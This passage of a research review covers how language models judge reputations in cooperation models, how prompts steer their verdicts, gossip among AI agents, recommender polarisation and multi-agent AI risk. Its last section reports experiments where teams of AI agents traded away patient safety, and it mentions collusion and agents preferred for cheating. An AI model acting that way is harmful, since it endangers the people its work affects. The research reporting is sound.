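The models' judgements are largely the same when the recipient is good. They rate helping as good, and all but Llama 2 7B usually rate refusing as bad. Their judgements differ when the recipient is bad, especially on whether a donor may refuse to help. In most families, newer and larger versions move from Image Score towards Simple Standing. With public reputations and b/c = 5, this shift raises the cooperation index from about 0.51 towards 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to Stern Judging, the best of the four norms in that setting, and no model exactly matches Shunning, the worst.

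The index values for the standard norms assume perfect judgment of conduct towards good recipients, and small lapses there turn out to matter. With public reputations and no errors, the model's equations imply that discriminators earn more than defectors only if their share of the population exceeds

c / (b × (d_GC − d_GD)).

At b/c = 5 this threshold is 20% for all four standard norms and 25% for GPT-4o, which approves a fifth of refusals to help good people. For Llama 2 7B it is over 100%, so selection never favours discriminators. Even the small rise for GPT-4o matters, because in a finite population discriminators have to reach the threshold by chance, against selection, and the probability of that falls quickly as the threshold rises. Pires and colleagues find little cooperation under GPT-4o's norm. They also find much less under Gemini 2.0 Flash than under Phi-4. The two models judge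 behaviour towards bad recipients similarly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash approves 25% of refusals to help good people, while Phi-4 approves 3%.

### Why private reputations reverse the ranking

Among the language models that Pires and colleagues feature, Llama 3.3 70B produces the most cooperation when reputations are public but almost none when they are private. Claude 3.5 Haiku produces a moderate amount in both cases. When reputations are private, everyone still consults the same language model, but each person gives it their own opinion of the recipient, so two people can get opposite verdicts on the same donor.

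How often this happens depends on how much the recipient's reputation affects the verdict. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the recipient from good to bad makes a helper 74 percentage points less likely to be judged good and a refuser 80 points more likely. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the changes are 4 and 13 points. Disagreement about one person therefore spreads easily under Llama's norm but hardly at all under Haiku's. This is the punishment dilemma again, so the shift towards Simple Standing helps only where people share their opinions or can look them up.

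### What the averages hide

A value of 0.5 for d_BD could mean that a model judges refusals inconsistently in the same situation, or that it consistently approves them in some situations and condemns them in others. The population model treats both cases as a 50% chance of approval. Context does matter, since approval of refusing a bad recipient was almost 40% lower across the 21 models when the prompt specified a concrete need, costs and benefits than when it was vague. Pires and colleagues plot the resulting uncertainty around each norm, but everyone in their simulated population still faces the same odds of approval.

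Names mattered less, though changing the gender or apparent region of the two people shifted average verdicts by up to almost 10%. Models judged a woman who refused to help a man more leniently than a man who refused to help a woman. The two-group model of Smit and Santos could show how such biases affect cooperation over time, since it allows the norm to depend on who is judged.

Some models often declined to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 did so mostly when the donor had refused to help or the prompt left out the costs. The analysis excludes unanswered prompts, so these two models' figures for donors who refused to help cover only the cases they judged.

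### Steering the verdicts

Pires and colleagues then added one of four instructions to the prompts and tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

- Motivation told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four models moved towards Image Score. Gemini's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and its approval of refusing them fell from 0.70 to 0.44.
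- Signalling asked whether the verdict clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged its absence. All four approved fewer refusals to help bad recipients, with Gemini falling from 0.70 to 0.30.
- Empathising asked what the model would have done in the donor's place. Phi-4 became more forgiving of refusals (0.53 to 0.84), while Llama became harsher even on people who helped good recipients (0.85 to 0.43).
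- Universalisation asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged in the same way. Llama then called almost everyone bad, including 98% of those who helped good recipients.

Qwen barely changed under any of them. The results for motivation suggest that asking for cooperation doesn't reliably produce a good norm. With public reputations, moving towards Image Score can help a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose norm is initially a mixture of Image Score and Shunning, but it takes Phi-4 away from the norms that work better. Moving towards Image Score makes more sense when reputations are private. The models seem to have treated "maximise cooperation" as an instruction to praise cooperation, which leaves out the need to protect the reputations of those who refuse to cooperate with defectors.

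### One chatbot for everyone

The population model assumes that everybody consults the same language model and fully adopts its verdict. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that this is the simplest case and suggest studying several language models and unequal access to them. Partial adoption would be easy to add if reputations are public and each verdict comes from one randomly chosen observer. If a share λ of observers follows the language model's norm and the rest follow a human one, the population behaves as if it had a single norm that averages the two with weights λ and 1 − λ. Mixing norms would do more harm with private reputations, because observers could disagree about a donor even when they agreed about the recipient.

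In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time, so a chatbot's reasoning can pass for a person's. This does not show how far people would let a chatbot's advice change what they think of a neighbour.

### Newer models and gossip

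The models that Pires and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before. Santos's staff page, the University of Amsterdam's *Dr. F.P. (Fernando) Pascoal Dos Santos*, lists work from 2026 but no later version of the study. The closest follow-up is by Wei and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their three-player public goods game between September and December 2025. For each situation, they asked each model 50 times whether a player's action was acceptable, labelling the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words.

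Given only the rules of the game, both models made judgements that largely matched Image Score. An abstract three-player game differs from a story about Wei and Mei, so this result does not show that the move towards Simple Standing has reversed. The labels were also not entirely neutral, because the prompt described contributing as voluntarily shouldering a burden for a shared outcome.

Two versions of the prompt added background information. One summarised the norms known to work between pairs, and the other explained that refusing to contribute can be a legitimate sanction against free riders. Both made the models more willing to approve of refusal, mainly when both other players were bad. When exactly one was bad, the models approved of it only in a minority of cases. This case matters most for keeping defectors out, because when defectors are rare, a group of three seldom contains two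 of them. The motivation prompt, by comparison, pushed models towards Image Score. These results suggest that it helps to tell a model when refusal is justified, and that stating the goal is not enough.

Language models can also act, pass on gossip and respond to it themselves. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a system in which they describe one another in words, attach a score from −1 to 1 and cut ties with those they distrust. The system sustained cooperation, which collapsed without it. The agents tended to pass on good news about others, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip.

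In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested gossip in a donation game in which no two agents meet twice. The agents were told to serve their own long-term interest and believed that the game would go on indefinitely. Without gossip, agents based on six of the eight language models never helped. When recipients could broadcast a message about each donor, cooperation rose for all eight, to between 60% and 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never helping to always helping. Each agent made only four decisions as donor per run, so the experiment shows that cooperation can start this way but gives little evidence of how long it lasts.

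Gossip did not make the agents help indiscriminately. When the game had a known end, where theory predicts defection from the start, the reasoning models mostly defected, while some chat models kept helping. Reasoning models also tended to criticise defectors, whereas chat models mainly made neutral comments about them. The leniency that Wei and colleagues found in judges may therefore matter less among agents whose own payoffs are at stake.

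Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, much like the good and bad labels in Santos's models. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when they had one, several models cooperated less than with full messages, in which the speaker can explain what a donor did and why they object to it.

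## From the models to AI design and governance

Santos has also studied the widely used algorithms behind suggestions such as "People you may know". In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) built a model in which people's opinions and friendships change together. They varied how strongly recommendations depended on the number of mutual friends. When the recommendations favoured people with many mutual friends, tight-knit communities formed, and opinions in different communities could stay far apart because people met fewer opposing views. This happened even when nobody chose or dropped friends because of their opinions.

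A simple case shows why the strength of this dependence matters. Suppose two groups have 10,000 people each, and everyone has about 500 friends in their own group and 100 in the other, chosen at random. Two people from the same group then share about 26 friends on average, and two people from different groups share about 10. If the platform recommends strangers in proportion to the number of shared friends, about 71% of its recommendations stay within a group. That is lower than the 83% of existing friendships that do, so the recommendations slowly mix the groups. If the platform uses the square of the number of shared friends instead, about 86% stay within a group and the division deepens.

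In an article for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, the three researchers conclude that small changes to recommendations can have large effects on polarisation, and that platforms might use them to reduce it. Which changes help depends on how people react to outsiders. Recommending people with few shared friends led to more moderate opinions in a population where contact brings some people closer together and drives others apart. Santos later returned to the problem with Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026).

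A separate model supports the basic mechanism. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), connecting people to friends of friends produced more polarisation and more fragmented networks than letting them connect with anyone who shared their opinion. Evidence from real platforms is less clear. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, reports no consistent effect on polarisation. It reports more evidence for effects on what people see than for effects on what they think.

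Santos's largest project on the subject is RE-LINK, for which the European Research Council awarded him about 1.5 million euros over five years (University of Amsterdam, *ERC Starting Grant for eight UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers*, 2023). In his proposal, listed in the EU's research database CORDIS as *Understanding the impact of link recommendations on social dynamics*, he plans to model how behaviour evolves on a network while a recommender changes the network, and to use evolutionary game theory to find out which behaviours are stable. He then wants to design recommenders that support cooperation, collective action and the debunking of misinformation, and to test them with simulations, online experiments and real-world data. The online experiments and real-world data matter most because the evidence is so mixed.

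### From copying to learning

CORDIS lists *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) among RE-LINK's publications. Its fourteen authors include Santos and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The paper proposes joining two fields. Complexity science, which includes evolutionary game theory, explains cooperation with models simple enough to analyse, in which cooperating is a predefined action. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards in a richer environment, where they must first discover what cooperating consists of. Its simulations need a lot of computation and are noisy and hard to interpret.

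Barfuss and colleagues are frank about the weakness of models based on copying. Such models assume that agents measure success in the same way and can observe both what others do and how well it works. That is hard to apply to agents in different positions, such as a buyer and a seller. Their alternative keeps the mathematics of complexity science but lets each agent learn for itself. In any given situation, the agent updates the probability of taking action a as follows:

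new probability of a = old probability of a × exp(η × δ(a)) / Z.

Here δ(a) measures how much better or worse than expected the action turned out on average, η is the learning rate, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions, each update multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp(η × (δ₁ − δ₂)). In the replicator equation, the standard description of a very large evolving population, the odds of one strategy against another likewise grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in payoff. An idealised learner's probabilities therefore change in the same way as the shares of strategies in a population. This partly answers the objection that AI agents do not copy one another, although real learning algorithms are noisier than the equation.

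In the paper's worked example, two agents in a prosperous environment can each contribute to a public good or defect. Each defector adds ten percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses at the next step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step, and the chance of recovery is 1% per step. Whether the agents learn to cooperate depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they care about future rewards. They always learn to defect when it is below 0.7 and to cooperate when it is above 0.85. Between those values, either outcome is possible, depending on how they start.

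If the discount factor rises slowly, defecting agents switch to cooperation at about 0.83, but once they cooperate they continue until it has fallen to 0.7. Because of this history-dependence, a temporary incentive could have a lasting effect, and two systems with identical settings could behave in opposite ways. Learning also takes about ten times as long near the tipping point as at high discount factors, so a short test might end before the agents have settled.

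Barfuss and colleagues believe that joining the two fields provides "the necessary foundations for a genuine science of collective, cooperative intelligence". Their claim is about the combination, not evolutionary game theory alone. They support it with a review of earlier work and an example with two agents and two states. They also say that researchers do not yet know which details of a learning algorithm matter for the group or how cooperation can emerge among many different intelligent agents. "Foundation" is a fair word for a set of exact concepts and mechanisms to look for, but it is too strong if it implies that an engineer could derive a safe design from the theory.

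### Hybrid populations, delegation and regulation

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), again including Santos, propose six research directions for such a science: social behaviour in hybrid populations, culture that machines produce or filter, the joint evolution of language and behaviour, delegation to AI, differences in how humans and AI form judgments, and the joint evolution of AI development and regulation.

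Han and colleagues defend using very simple artificial agents to model hybrid populations of humans and AI. Experiments have shown that a few bots acting partly at random can help people coordinate on a network, and that a few players who cooperate persistently can stabilise cooperation among more selfish ones. Models with fixed-strategy agents can give an intuition for such effects, although Han and colleagues acknowledge that these agents are far simpler than current AI.

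Santos's models of hybrid populations leave out the choice to delegate. Their artificial agents act for nobody in particular, whereas a personal assistant acts for its user. Han and colleagues review experiments on delegation, which had mixed results. In some, groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss, and they succeeded more often when participants chose or programmed an agent to play for them. A likely reason is that delegating commits people in advance, so they cannot react in anger to what others do. But individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather have played the game themselves.

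In other experiments, delegation made people more dishonest, and they preferred agents that would cheat without being openly told to. People also cooperated less with machines than with humans, and exploited machines they expected to cooperate. Han and colleagues warn that rules requiring AI systems to cooperate with every user may make exploitation normal. The models of hybrid populations show a similar problem with machines that help everyone.

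In AI development, the players are firms, users and regulators. Han and colleagues contrast this with climate change, where everyone shares the risk if too few people contribute. In AI, the leading firm may gain a large advantage, and they suggest that many of the most severe risks may fall first on a system's own developers and users. That assumption matters because a firm has much less reason to be careful when its mistakes mostly hurt outsiders rather than itself, which makes regulation more important. The assumption looks weakest for the most serious cases, such as an AI system that helps someone attack people who have never used it.

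Most existing models of AI development describe a race with one winner. Han and colleagues want models that also allow several kinds of AI to coexist, laboratories to share safety tests, and users to abandon systems they distrust. They ask, for example, whether public scandals change developers' incentives and when profit-sharing schemes reduce the pressure to compete. They do not offer a model that answers these questions, so their paper gives regulators little to act on yet.

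### The models and multi-agent risk

The cooperative AI programme, which Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) and a *Nature* article in 2021, focuses on the individual agent. According to Barfuss and colleagues, its main aim is to make advanced AI systems better at cooperating by prescribing how they should act or learn. Santos instead models a population and studies what happens when agents with a given behaviour join it. Both approaches are needed because an agent that is excellent at cooperating can still make defection advantageous.

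In the Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues stress that aligning each AI system with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They distinguish three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where they should compete. They also name seven risk factors that can lead to such failures.

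Santos's work bears most directly on conflict, since it is about social dilemmas. It also covers parts of several risk factors. The reputation models concern both trust and the selection pressures that determine what kinds of behaviour spread. The work on link recommendation concerns network effects, and the tipping points in *Collective cooperative intelligence* are an example of what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics.

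Collusion is a more awkward case, because cooperation can harm people outside the group. In the donation game, cooperation is good by construction, since b exceeds c and the game affects nobody else. If the players were instead rival sellers and "helping" meant keeping prices high, a norm that rewards helpers and punishes defectors would sustain a cartel, and this would register as a success on the cooperation index. The models also leave out much of what makes advanced AI different from earlier software, including security attacks, deliberate lies about reputations, and goals or abilities that emerge only when many systems act together.

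Hammond and colleagues use evolutionary game theory sparingly, as one of five research directions they propose for selection pressures. They write that there "may be further insights to gain" from it, and that future work should establish which of its concepts apply to AI and which need changing. Their examples include the 2019 model of fairness in hybrid populations by Santos and colleagues, and elsewhere they cite a paper he co-wrote on polarisation among language-model agents. Santos is not an author of the report, though Han, Leibo and Barfuss are.

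They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that applies the evolutionary idea to language models. Agents played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60%. The same selection process led to different outcomes depending on the model, which a theory with three standard strategies would not capture.

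Santos does not discuss catastrophic risk when he states his aims in the RE-LINK proposal and on his website. In the proposal he mentions radicalisation, misinformation and hate, and on the website he says he aims at "designing prosocial/fair AI". Han and colleagues include existential concerns among the risks of AI, but a sentence in a paper by seven authors is poor evidence of how likely any one of them thinks such an outcome is.

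### Firms, owners and missing data

A few firms train and update most deployed AI, which is a serious problem for any theory in which behaviour spreads from agent to agent. In the earlier example of discriminators and defectors with public reputations and b/c = 5, discriminators do better than defectors as long as they make up more than a fifth of the population. If everyone discriminates, copying and mutation, which change one agent at a time, would almost never bring the share of discriminators below a fifth. A firm that supplied more than four fifths of the agents could do so with a single update.

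The objection has little force against models in which humans do the copying and the artificial agent stays fixed, which is a reasonable picture of an AI model between updates. It matters more for populations of AI agents. Han and colleagues reply that selection also acts on AI models, because people favour some of them over others and firms train them on human feedback. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about developers, consumers and regulators. On this account, selection still operates, but it acts on a company's product rather than an agent's strategy, and the measure of success changes too. Users may prefer an assistant that gets them help without helping others, so selection by users could favour defection.

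Owners can also coordinate their agents. Han and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models usually treat artificial agents as independent, whereas real ones may serve a company or an interest group. They propose multilevel models in which both organisations and individual agents interact. The 2025 model by Pires and Santos is a first step because its artificial agents can share one database, but their operator has no interests of its own. People in different societies also see machines differently, and machines differ in form and ability. Han and colleagues list how to model these differences as an open problem.

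The models also lack data. Han and colleagues want researchers to calibrate them with experiments and field data, varying the share of AI agents, how transparent they are and whether they coordinate. Hammond and colleagues note that the strength of selection can be measured, but that estimates are usually specific to one population and setting. This is a serious limit for Santos's purposes, because the number of Samaritan machines needed for universal cooperation depended heavily on the strength of selection, and an estimate from a laboratory game may be of little use for a social network. Han and colleagues also leave open how to connect experiments that last an hour with dynamics that may take years. They answer these objections mostly with plans for research, so the objections stand until that research is done.

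### Predicting a group from a single agent

Recent experiments with language-model agents strongly support one premise of the population approach, that testing agents individually is not enough. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

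The agents could not meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Neither a model's behaviour as a single agent nor its gap on another task would have predicted these results.

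Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points in an analysis that accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The language model that coded these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have exaggerated the link between the behaviours and the outcomes. The explanation also worked less well for the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of safety.

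Those teams shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user, and the users competed for a shared resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

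A team of separate agents can outperform a single agent. In a simulated clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. When personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, they often completed it before reading a message about what one user needed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a platform rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns met the request, compared with 46% without the rule. Putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped.

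The clearest evidence comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent's prompt included a number. All nine agents saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall but distributed them differently among the groups. Agents running on the model Sol chose one of the options almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet nine of the 24 groups completed every job when the numbers differed, and none did when they were the same. Averages over individual agents can't show this difference, because the result depends on which agents make the same choice together.

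These experiments support Santos's case for studying populations more than they support his models. No agent in them copied a successful strategy, and the failures came from missed messages, inaction and unclear responsibility. Most of the remedies relied on instructions, a leader or a platform rule. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no leader available when agents belonging to different people happen to meet. Reputation might help there, since it needs no one in charge, but these studies did not test it.
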